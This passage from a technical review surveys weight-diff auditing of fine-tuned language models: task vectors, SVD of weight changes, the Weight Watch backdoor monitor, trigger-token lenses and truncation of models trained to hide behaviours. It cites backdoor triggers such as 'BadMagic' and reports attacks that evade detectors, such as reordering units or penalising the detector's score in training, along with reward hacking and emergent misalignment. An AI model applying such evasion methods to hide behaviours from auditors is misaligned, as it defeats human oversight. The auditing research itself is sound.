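An auditor can raise λ above 1 to look for behaviour that is too rare to notice in the tuned model. This applies the idea of logit diff amplification (LDA) to weights instead of logits. If the logits changed in exact proportion to the weights, setting λ to 1 + α would produce the same logits as LDA at strength α. In a real model they don't, so the two methods can give different results. Scaling the weights requires running only one model, while LDA requires running two. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ to get the best score on held-out data, not to expose hidden behaviour, so their results don't show how well raising λ works in an audit.

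Subtracting a task vector can show whether the weight change from fine-tuning causes a behaviour. Subtracting the whole vector from the tuned model restores the base model, which shows only that something in the tuning was responsible. Subtracting part of it is more informative. If resetting one layer to its base weights removes the behaviour but preserves other abilities, the behaviour in the tuned model depends on that layer's change. A random change of the same size in the same layer serves as a control.

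The opposite test starts with the base model and inserts the tuned weights one layer at a time. If the behaviour appears with only layer 14's tuned weights inserted, that layer's change is enough to produce it. Both tests on a 32-layer model require running the prompts on 64 hybrid models. A behaviour that depends on several layers may not appear with any one of them, so the auditor may also have to swap layers in groups.

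Finally, the cosine similarity between two task vectors compares two training runs:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = τ₁ · τ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The cosine between two task vectors is 1 if both runs moved the weights in the same direction, however far each moved them, and 0 if the directions are at right angles. If a second run from the same base gave (0.1, 0.3, 0), its cosine with (0.2, 0, −0.1) would be 0.02 / (0.224 × 0.316), or about 0.28.

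### Different weights, same behaviour

All these tests can mislead, because a large change in the weights may have no effect on behaviour. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input *x* by *a*, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by *b*:

f(*x*) = *b* · max(0, *ax*)

With (*a*, *b*) = (1, 1), the network passes positive inputs through unchanged. With (2, 0.5), it doubles them and then halves them, so every input gives the same output as before, although the weights have moved a distance of 1.12. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.2) covers only a quarter of that distance but increases every positive output by 44%.

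The table shows what happens when an auditor scales the change from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

| λ | *a* | *b* | Output for positive *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 (base) | 1 | 1 | *x* |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125*x* |
| 1 (tuned) | 2 | 0.5 | *x* |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the change or subtracting it from the base makes the network output zero, even though the change itself had no effect. Restoring one layer at a time is just as misleading. Each layer looks important because the new *a* alone doubles the output and the new *b* alone halves it.

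*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's output intact. If a unit's output grows in proportion to its input, its incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number. Two neurons in the same layer can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. In the attention layers of a language model, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix has no effect, since the model uses only their product. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that if a neuron never becomes active on the relevant inputs, its outgoing weights can take any value.

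These symmetries cause less trouble between a base model and its tuned version than between models trained separately. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and a short run is unlikely to make two neurons swap roles. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would also not make the change shown in the table. In the small network, the gradient for *a* is proportional to *b* and the gradient for *b* to *a*, so very small training steps keep *a*² − *b*² constant. This quantity is 0 at (1, 1) and 3.75 at (2, 0.5). Larger steps, and optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, don't preserve it exactly.

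In practice, weights can still be an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering directions into the weights of five models, then applied routine fine-tuning. In some runs the steered behaviour reverted even though the edit to the weights persisted. Someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model still had the behaviour.

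### When the arithmetic is reliable

Task arithmetic would be exact if a model's outputs changed in proportion to its weights. For a small enough change, they nearly do:

f(*x*; θ + τ) ≈ f(*x*; θ) + τ · ∇f(*x*; θ)

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each weight. In the tiny network, under the approximation, the change in the table multiplies positive inputs by 1 + 0.5λ. The true factor is 1 + 0.5λ − 0.5λ², so the error grows with the square of the step λ. At λ = 0.1, the approximate and true factors are 1.05 and 1.045, but at λ = 1 they are 1.5 and 1.

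Task vectors work best when fine-tuning is short and the learning rate is low. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that if training consists of one update computed from all the data, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient of the training loss, multiplied by the learning rate. Adding two such vectors is the same as taking one training step on both tasks. Further passes over the data introduce an error proportional to the square of the learning rate, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that this error also depends on the curvature of the loss. In experiments on image models, the first pass largely determined the direction and length of the final vector.

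*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested whether the linear approximation explains the results on CLIP. It applied the task vectors to a version of the model that follows the approximation exactly, and this version did clearly worse than the real fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors added, the smallest CLIP model averaged 71.4% accuracy and its linear version averaged 57.1%. Fine-tuning had therefore gone beyond the range where the approximation holds, yet the arithmetic still worked.

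They attribute this to weight disentanglement, meaning that a task's vector changes the outputs only for that task's inputs. An auditor can then add or remove the vector for digits without changing the outputs for pictures of cars, even if its effect on digits is far from linear. To measure disentanglement, they added two vectors together and counted how often the predictions on each task differed from those with that task's vector alone. Differences were rare close to the base model and more common when both coefficients exceeded 1, and the best λ was usually below 1.

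Amplification needs λ above 1, where the vectors interfere most with each other. A strange behaviour at λ = 2 may come from the scaling, so the auditor has to check whether it also appears in the tuned model.

### Specialised language models

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) applied task vectors to language models adapted for medicine. They subtracted each model's entire vector, then measured the model's average accuracy on ten medical benchmarks.

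| Family | Medical model | After subtraction | Model before medical tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.44% | 25.25% | 69.45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.18% | 74.38% | 75.24% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.34% | 78.87% | 78.85% |

Since the subtraction should restore the original model exactly, the last two columns should match. They nearly do for Qwen and Phi. For Llama they differ by 44 points, so either the subtraction was not exact or the test conditions changed. The table suggests that medical tuning added only about three points, though Tanwar and colleagues attribute Llama's 65% drop to removing the vector.

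They also compared Qwen2.5 models tuned for chat, programming, mathematics and medicine. The medical vector was at right angles to the mathematics and programming vectors, which were somewhat similar to each other. Ilharco and colleagues had found the same pattern in image tasks and suggested that right angles allow vectors to be combined with little interference. The evidence from Qwen is weaker, because adding the mathematics and medical vectors produced a model that was much better at medicine than the mathematics model but beat the medical model on only three of nine mathematics tests.

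To find where new knowledge enters, Tanwar and colleagues also calculated how much of the change to each matrix, as a fraction of its length, lay along the original matrix's strongest output directions. The fraction was between 0.91 and 0.99 for the key and value matrices in the attention layers, but between 0.2 and 0.46 for the gate and up matrices in the feed-forward layers. They concluded that tuning adds new directions mainly in the gate and up matrices. The shapes of the matrices may explain much of this contrast. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so their outputs span at most 4,096 of the 14,336 possible directions. A random change would therefore typically score no more than √(4,096 / 14,336), or about 0.53. The feed-forward matrix that converts the result back to 4,096 numbers has no such limit, and it scored at least 0.975.

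### Separating shared from unique parts

A task vector contains everything that tuning changed, including effects common to almost any fine-tuning. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) separates the shared part of a task vector from the unique part by comparing several task vectors from the same base. Suppose one vector changes a layer's output only along directions 1 and 2, and another only along directions 1 and 3. Projecting onto the first set and then the second leaves direction 1 intact and erases the others, so direction 1 is shared. Real vectors don't line up perfectly, so the method counts a direction as shared if at least 85% of it survives. It then subtracts the shared part from each vector and keeps the remainder as the unique part.

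The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text and compared the result with seven other versions fine-tuned on subjects such as physics and the Roman Empire. They then subtracted either the whole toxic vector or only its unique part from the original model. The control score is the average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Control score |
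|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting the unique part removed more toxicity and did less damage than subtracting the whole vector, which is good evidence that the whole vector mixes toxicity with other things. An auditor could use the same separation to isolate a suspicious change more cleanly before scaling or removing it. However, "unique" only means absent from the other vectors in the collection. When the team used just two vectors to find the unique part, the control scores fell fastest as they subtracted more of it.

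### Comparing training runs

Similar training changes the weights in similar ways. In the experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, cosine similarity was highest between task vectors for reading digits and between those for two sets of satellite images. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) found that in models that control robots, updates for the same task aligned strongly even when the surroundings differed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looked for the weights behind emergent misalignment and found that they overlapped more between different harmful datasets than between any harmful dataset and a set of trivia questions.

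Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, give the clearest numbers for language models. They tuned 15 copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on 585 transcripts of one role in a word or grid game. In Taboo, for instance, one role gives clues and the other guesses. For every feed-forward matrix, they measured how much the five strongest input directions of the weight changes in two copies overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The overlap averaged 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games, compared with 0.0015 for random directions.

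Even unrelated games had a similarity of 0.239, about 160 times what chance would produce, perhaps because every copy learned from the same kind of transcript under the same settings. An auditor who wants to know whether two runs taught the same behaviour should therefore compare their similarity with that of other fine-tuned models rather than with zero.

Similarity is also a poor guide to how training affects performance. The two Taboo roles had an overlap of 0.357, but training on either lowered the score on the other by about 13 points out of 100. Two roles in different grid games had an overlap of 0.447, and training on either improved the other by 7 to 10 points. Momentè and colleagues conclude that the weights record what a model trained on, but that testing whether the training helps elsewhere requires playing the games. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it could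 not have captured the one-sided cases.

A developer could apply the comparison during training by saving the model at intervals, subtracting the starting weights, and calculating the cosine between the result and the task vector of a model known to have an unwanted behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vector's direction settles early in training, so a warning might come well before the end. Tanwar and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring but didn't test it. Because the vectors for unrelated games overlap, the developer should first remove the shared part from the reference vector. Otherwise, a familiar format alone may trigger a warning.

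### Models with different architectures

Subtraction fails when two models have different architectures. Their matrices differ in size and number, so many weights have no counterpart. Even if the sizes match, separately trained models use their neurons for different things, so subtracting the weights of neuron 5 in one model from those of neuron 5 in the other gives a meaningless result.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid the problem by comparing what fine-tuning does instead of the weights it changes. Their main experiments used models that convert images and texts into vectors. The cosine between an image's vector and a text's vector, called their affinity, indicates how well the two match. For each task they chose a fixed set of images and text prompts and recorded, for every image and prompt,

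shift = affinity after tuning − affinity before tuning

Suppose an aerial photograph of a motorway has affinities of 0.20 with "a photo of a highway" and 0.22 with "a photo of a forest". If tuning changes these to 0.31 and 0.15, the shifts are 0.11 and −0.07. The full table of shifts has one row per image and one column per prompt, so its size doesn't depend on the model.

Park and Cho calculated these tables for six models and eight tasks and compared them by cosine similarity. Different models tuned on the same task had an average similarity of 0.473, while one model tuned on different tasks had an average of 0.227. The tables therefore reflect the task more than the model, though not in every case. The tables for two tasks with satellite images had a similarity of 0.573, higher than the 0.473 average for a single task across models.

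A cosine of 0.473 also allows for large differences between models. If each table were the sum of a part common to all models and an unrelated part of the same length, the cosine would be 0.5. So roughly half of what the method measures, in squared length, is specific to the model. The common part was still useful. When the team edited one model to reproduce shifts measured on two others, the edited model gained 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other, about 80% and 74% of what its own shifts would have given.

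The method compares affinities between images and texts, or sounds and texts, that the model places in a common space, so it does not work on a language model that only writes text. The tables record effects on chosen inputs, so the method, like measurements of predictions or answers, will miss a change that those inputs do not reveal.

### Compared with crosscoders

A task vector contains the whole change in weights between a base model and its tuned version, including any backdoor, whereas the differences a crosscoder finds depend on its training text and dictionary size. The subtraction also takes little compute, and researchers can test the causal effects of part of the change directly by adding it to a working model. Testing a crosscoder feature requires a separate steering experiment, and even a successful one doesn't identify the weights responsible.

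But a task vector is a list of billions of unlabelled numbers. If a model was trained on false claims about baking, a reader couldn't tell from its task vector that the training was about baking. Researchers still have to find prompts that bring out a behaviour before they can connect it to the weights by scaling or removing the vector. A crosscoder's features, by contrast, come with example passages that may suggest a behaviour nobody had thought to test.

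Some behaviours may also be easier to recognise in activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of activation directions linked to emergent misalignment. When the experimenters removed those directions from the activations throughout training, the tuned model gave no misaligned answers. When they instead stopped the weights from changing along the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that tuning can use a direction without changing the weights along it. Because the directions existed before tuning, a crosscoder might represent them without listing them as differences.

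Interpreting the numbers therefore takes a further step, such as splitting each matrix's change into its strongest directions or training a model to describe it.

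## Splitting a weight change into its strongest directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. For a weight difference, the sum is

ΔW = σ₁ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂ **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + σ₃ **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction **v**, an output direction **u** and a strength σ, called its singular value. For an activation **a**, the component changes the layer's output by σ(**v** · **a**) along **u**. All the directions have length 1, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have 4,096 components, so SVD makes a weight change easier to study only if a few components account for most of the change's effect.

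The rank of a matrix is the number of components with a nonzero singular value. It counts a barely measurable component the same as a dominant one, so researchers often use the stable rank instead:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If the singular values are 4, 1 and 0.5, the rank is 3 but the stable rank is (16 + 1 + 0.25) / 16, or about 1.08. With four equal values, the rank and stable rank are both 4. The first component's share of the squared size of the change is 1 divided by the stable rank, which is 93% in the first case and 25% in the second.

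A strong component can matter less than a weak one, because a singular value gives the effect per unit of activation, and activations can be much larger along some input directions than along others. Suppose an activation in the first example measures 0.1 along the first input direction and 5 along the third. The first component then changes the output by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the third changes it by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Later layers may also be more sensitive to some output directions than to others.

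Some weight changes have a low rank by construction. LoRA trains two thin matrices, **B** with *r* columns and **A** with *r* rows, and sets

ΔW = (α / *r*) **BA**

where α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank of this product cannot exceed *r*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an *r* of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and SVD returns at most 16 components. A low rank in a LoRA model is therefore no evidence that the behaviour it learned is simple. A stable rank far below *r* is more informative, because training could have used all *r* directions equally.

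### Weight Watch

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor a deployed model. Their method, Weight Watch, takes two matrices from each layer, the last one in the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and the last one in the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Both add their output directly to the activation that the next layer receives, so their output directions can be compared with activations. For each matrix, the method subtracts the base model's version and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of the difference, or 40 per layer.

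These directions come without labels, and the detector needs ordinary conversations to establish a normal range for each one. As the tuned model processes these conversations, the detector calculates the cosine similarity between each direction and each token's activation, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. Suppose the cosines for one direction stay between −0.08 and 0.12 over thousands of chats. If a token in a new prompt has a cosine of 0.45, the detector flags the prompt and widens the range to include 0.45.

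Some harmless chats will set a record by chance. If *n* − 1 ordinary chats have gone before and the next one comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *n*. It therefore has a chance of 1/*n* of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. For *t* directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 28 layers has 28 × 40 = 1,120 directions, which gives

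2 × 1,120 / 10,000 = 22.4% after 10,000 chats

2 × 1,120 / 1,000,000 = 0.224% after a million

The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual chat often sets records along many directions at once. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their main tests on about 45,000 chats. The bound for that many chats is between 5% and 6%, but they measured false-positive rates below 1%. The calculation assumes that future chats resemble past ones. If the model's users or their topics change, false positives will increase until the ranges adjust.

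### Catching backdoors in use

The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The table gives the share of triggered requests that the detector flagged, first from the prompt alone and then after the model had answered. For full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, the figures are averages over 15 saved copies.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged after answer |
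|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One invented word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two invented words together | 100% | 100% |
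| Full fine-tuning | Either of two invented words | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One string per model, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the one weak result to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats and had already widened the normal ranges. They trained a replacement with three invented words as triggers, and the detector flagged 53% of prompts and 70% of answers. The improvement on prompts supports their explanation, but the detector still missed 30% of triggered answers, so common words are not the whole reason. The range of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary excludes this case.

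Detection also depends on how well the attacker trained the backdoor. For an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which learned from inconsistent data and often wrote incoherent answers, average detection from the prompt alone ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the type of trigger. Subtracting the base model's weights matters too. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the tuned weights directly, the detector caught every triggered prompt for two of the five poisoned reinforcement-learning models but only about 6% for two others, with false alarms on nearly 10% of ordinary chats.

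Weight Watch caught more triggered requests than a simple activation-based detector on the same five models. The simple detector measures the distance between the base and tuned models' activations at the middle layer and flags the prompts with the largest distances. At a false-positive rate of about 2%, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered requests, depending on the model, while Weight Watch caught at least 98.7% on every model.

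The distance does not distinguish between causes of a large change, and safety training had also altered how these models process harmful requests. On one model, the simple detector flagged 72% of harmful requests without the trigger and 12% of those with it. Weight Watch checks each direction separately, so a trigger can stand out along one direction even if the total change is unremarkable.

Methods that look for structure in the activations of a single model need examples of the trigger. On one poisoned model, Zhong and Raghunathan tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when there were only ten.

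### Auditing three public models

Monitoring can detect a trigger only after a user types it. To find out in advance what a model has learned, an auditor can run a large collection of text through it and read the passages that score highest and lowest on each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan first tried this on a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The name appeared in 1.8% of that model's highest- and lowest-scoring passages, compared with 0.1% or less for five other models.

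They then examined the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten of the highest-scoring and ten of the lowest-scoring conversations and summarised each group in a label of at most ten words. They searched these labels for keywords. "Emoji" matched 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. "Math" or "formula" matched 64 of Llama's, 23 of Qwen's and 15 of OLMo's. Only Qwen had directions with political labels, six in all. All three models had a few directions about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

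The models' answers supported some of these leads. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, the number of emoji directions was not a reliable measure of how often a model used emojis, since Llama had more of these directions than OLMo but used emojis less.

OLMo's developers have published its fine-tuning data, so the labels on its directions can be checked against that data. The table compares each topic's share of samples from the data with the number of directions whose labels mention that topic.

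| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of preference data | OLMo directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Midjourney prompts | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |

The audit found Midjourney, a rare topic, but nothing about politics, which was many times more common. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject does not always change behaviour. For example, OLMo was trained on plenty of mathematics, yet it solves only 8.5% of the school problems in GSM8K.

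The labels may be another reason. Each one is a short summary of what ten conversations share, so it can omit a topic that appears in only a few of them. For one of Llama's directions, the lowest-scoring conversation and one other were about Chinese political doctrine, while the rest were about programming, Japanese grammar and other subjects. The label mentioned only sentences that break off in the middle.

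An open-ended audit of this kind can find a trigger only if the trigger occurs in the scanned text. If none of a million conversations contains "BadMagic", the direction that responds to it will get a label based on whatever else activates it slightly. The near-perfect detection rates in the previous table come from prompts to which the experimenters had added the trigger. They measure how well the method detects a trigger when someone uses it, but they are weak evidence of an auditor's chance of discovering a backdoor before then.

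### Reading directions without user text

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) avoid this limit by calculating which tokens each of Weight Watch's output directions would make more likely. The simplest method, the logit lens, feeds each direction straight into the model's output layer and skips the layers in between. A more accurate version, the J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers on ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates that matrix with less noise.

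They planted several kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed reply, a topic worked into normal answers and a negative view of one person. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens from the J++-lens included a word that named the hidden behaviour. In half of the settings, training had penalised the model for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The penalty pushed such words far down the lists from Diff Mining and the activation difference lens, which both rely on traces in ordinary text, but hardly moved them in the weight-based lists.

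Other attacks target the weights. An attacker can reorder a model's hidden units without changing its behaviour, which makes the weight difference large and meaningless. Training only the matrices that read activations, not those that write to them, also defeats the method. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that reordering would be detectable because the difference would be unusually large, but Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted every attack. Their scoring also requires knowing the right word, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in the lists.

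The matrices that read activations may identify the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token matches the new input directions. The trigger came first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to recognise a phrase, and someone still has to check whether the phrase triggers anything.

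Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains why such rankings need a comparison group. The rankings of all tokens for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one model had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. Khilar scores each token by how far it exceeds its average in a few harmless fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger phrase. An attacker who added the score to the training objective as a penalty defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

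Even a correct trace may not be the cause of the behaviour. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of attempts.

People who screen thousands of shared LoRA files may only need to know whether each one contains a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate 20 statistics from the weight changes in the attention layers and train a simple classifier on them. It separated poisoned files from harmless ones with 100% accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds, and the patterns it learns may not carry over to other models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), backdoors increased the size of the change in only a few matrices of one small model but in all the matrices of another.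 A detector that was perfect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored an AUC of 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model, where ordinary variation between training runs exceeded the effect of the backdoor.

### Keeping only the strongest component

SVD rank truncation, the weight-based technique in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, replaces each weight difference with its first component, σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ. The researchers add the results to the base model and question the simplified model. The idea came from the weight changes in AuditBench's models. In one document-trained model, most of the changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first component held at least half of their squared size. The researchers guessed that this component carries the hidden behaviour and that weaker ones carry the training against confession. If so, the truncated model should have the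 behaviour and admit to it.

The first experiments gave each truncated model 15 general prompts asking whether it had any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the replies and proposed ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was between 85% and 98% for document-trained models, depending on the training against confession, and between 18% and 38% for transcript-trained ones. Averaged over both groups, truncation did better than any tool previously tested on AuditBench but, unlike those tools, it requires the base model.

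In one successful case, the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When asked to confess, the full model made a general remark about hedging on controversial topics. The truncated model replied that it might be too agreeable with people who mention certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas.

The gap between the groups has two possible explanations, and both could be true. The first is that transcript-trained models have less self-knowledge, because they were trained only on examples of their behaviour, whereas document-trained models were trained on descriptions of it. Before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed in 59% of cases and transcript-trained models in 10.5%. Even if truncation completely removed the effects of that training, most transcript-trained models would still have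 little self-knowledge to report. The second is that the behaviour and its concealment may be mixed across several components in transcript-trained models, since their stable ranks were higher. To separate the two explanations, one could ask the truncated models for ordinary answers instead of confessions and check whether the behaviour appears.

The central claim, that the first component holds the behaviour and the others hold its concealment, remains untested. Keeping only the first component also makes the weight change smaller. At a stable rank of 1.5, it removes a third of the squared size. The training against confession came last, and its effect may be fragile enough for any such reduction to disrupt it. A control could scale down the full weight change by the same amount. If that model confessed just as readily, the first direction would have no special role. Adding only the second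 component to the base model, or removing it from the tuned one, would test the claim about concealment.

AuditBench also suits the method because each model has just one hidden behaviour. The model with 52 hidden biases, which Kocher and colleagues examined with Diff Mining, was harder. Its matrices had much higher stable ranks.

| Components kept | Biases correctly identified | Investigator suspected a link to reward models |
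|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The investigator could make only ten guesses, so three correct guesses is a better result than it looks. But the trial was brief and covered only one model, and an auditor who examined only the first component would have learned nothing. Stable rank could indicate how many components to keep, but no one has established a rule for this.

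### Full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

AuditBench's models all use LoRA, which affects the directions found in the tuned weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues applied SVD to whole weight matrices before and after tuning. They call a direction in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B models tuned with LoRA, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to 256. They disappeared at rank 2,048, and full fine-tuning produced almost none.

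Intruder dimensions appeared even in models trained on mathematics or programming, so a prominent new direction is not in itself a warning sign. Reducing their strength after training improved the models' predictions of ordinary text, with little loss of performance on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that these directions cause much of the forgetting in LoRA models. An auditor who amplifies or isolates one may therefore see damage from the tuning method as well as the behaviour the model learned.

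Full fine-tuning can change existing directions unevenly, so ΔW can have a few dominant directions even without intruder dimensions. Weight Watch detected most backdoors in fully fine-tuned models, so the 20 strongest directions can carry useful information even when the model wasn't trained with LoRA. The kind of training determines whether a single direction would be enough.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this for reasoning in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They took models trained with reinforcement learning on all the weights, kept only the first component of each weight change, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. This retained 99% of the tuned model's reasoning performance on average. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more components.

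This seems to contradict *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which reported that such changes are sparse but nearly full-rank. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change, yet the average rank of the weight differences was more than 99% of the maximum. Sparse changes can have full rank. For example, a four-by-four matrix whose only nonzero entries are equal numbers on its diagonal is 75% zeros, but its rank and stable rank are both 4.

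A high-rank weight change can also have one direction that is much stronger than the rest. Suppose a weight difference has 1,000 singular values, the first equal to 4 and the others to 0.5. Its rank is 1,000 and its stable rank is 265.75 / 16, or about 16.6. The first component is eight times as strong as any other but holds only 6% of the squared size. To match the size of the complete change, it must be scaled up by a factor of √16.6, or about 4.1. Cai and colleagues' truncated models therefore exaggerate one part of the tuning, which could make a behaviour look more important than it is in the original model.

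*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, by Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), found this shape, one large singular value followed by a long tail that holds most of the squared size, in nearly all the matrices it examined. Discarding the tail and keeping only the enlarged first component lowered the scores of four models trained by reinforcement learning, by about 4 points on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, and about 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A fifth model improved on both, but it had also had supervised training. Truncation that preserves a model's reasoning could therefore remove a change in safety behaviour that the auditor is looking for.

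Some of the sparsity comes from storing weights at low precision. Most developers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a training step has no visible effect if it moves a weight by less than about 1/256 of its value. A weight of 0.5 must move by about 0.002 to change the stored value. Reinforcement learning normally uses steps too small to move most weights that far, and the sparsity disappears at higher precision. Rounding each entry separately can also turn a low-rank change into one of nearly full rank, so a rank calculated from stored weights may exaggerate the number of directions that training used.

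In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. They argue that rounding alone cannot explain where the changes occur. In five runs from the same model with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The locations of the changes therefore partly reflect the starting model, as Khilar's token rankings did, so an auditor should not treat them as a record of what the training taught.

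The strongest directions may still help a developer who can monitor training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that they drifted more in a model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward than in a clean model. The comparison requires a stable, clean run as a reference, which an outsider with only the final weights doesn't have.

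### Compared with sparse autoencoders

SVD finds the directions from the weight files alone, without any text, whereas training a crosscoder takes tens of GPU-hours by Khilar's estimate. Like any weight comparison, SVD also covers triggers that are missing from a dictionary's training text. Dictionaries have trouble even with concepts that appear in the text but are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which the accuracy score of SAE-based detection fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when examples of the concept went from half of the data to 1%.

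The advantage is smaller when interpreting the directions. Labelling a direction with Weight Watch requires conversations that activate it, just as labelling an SAE feature requires passages that activate it. The token lists of Petrowitsch and colleagues don't require conversations, but they give words instead of descriptions of behaviour.

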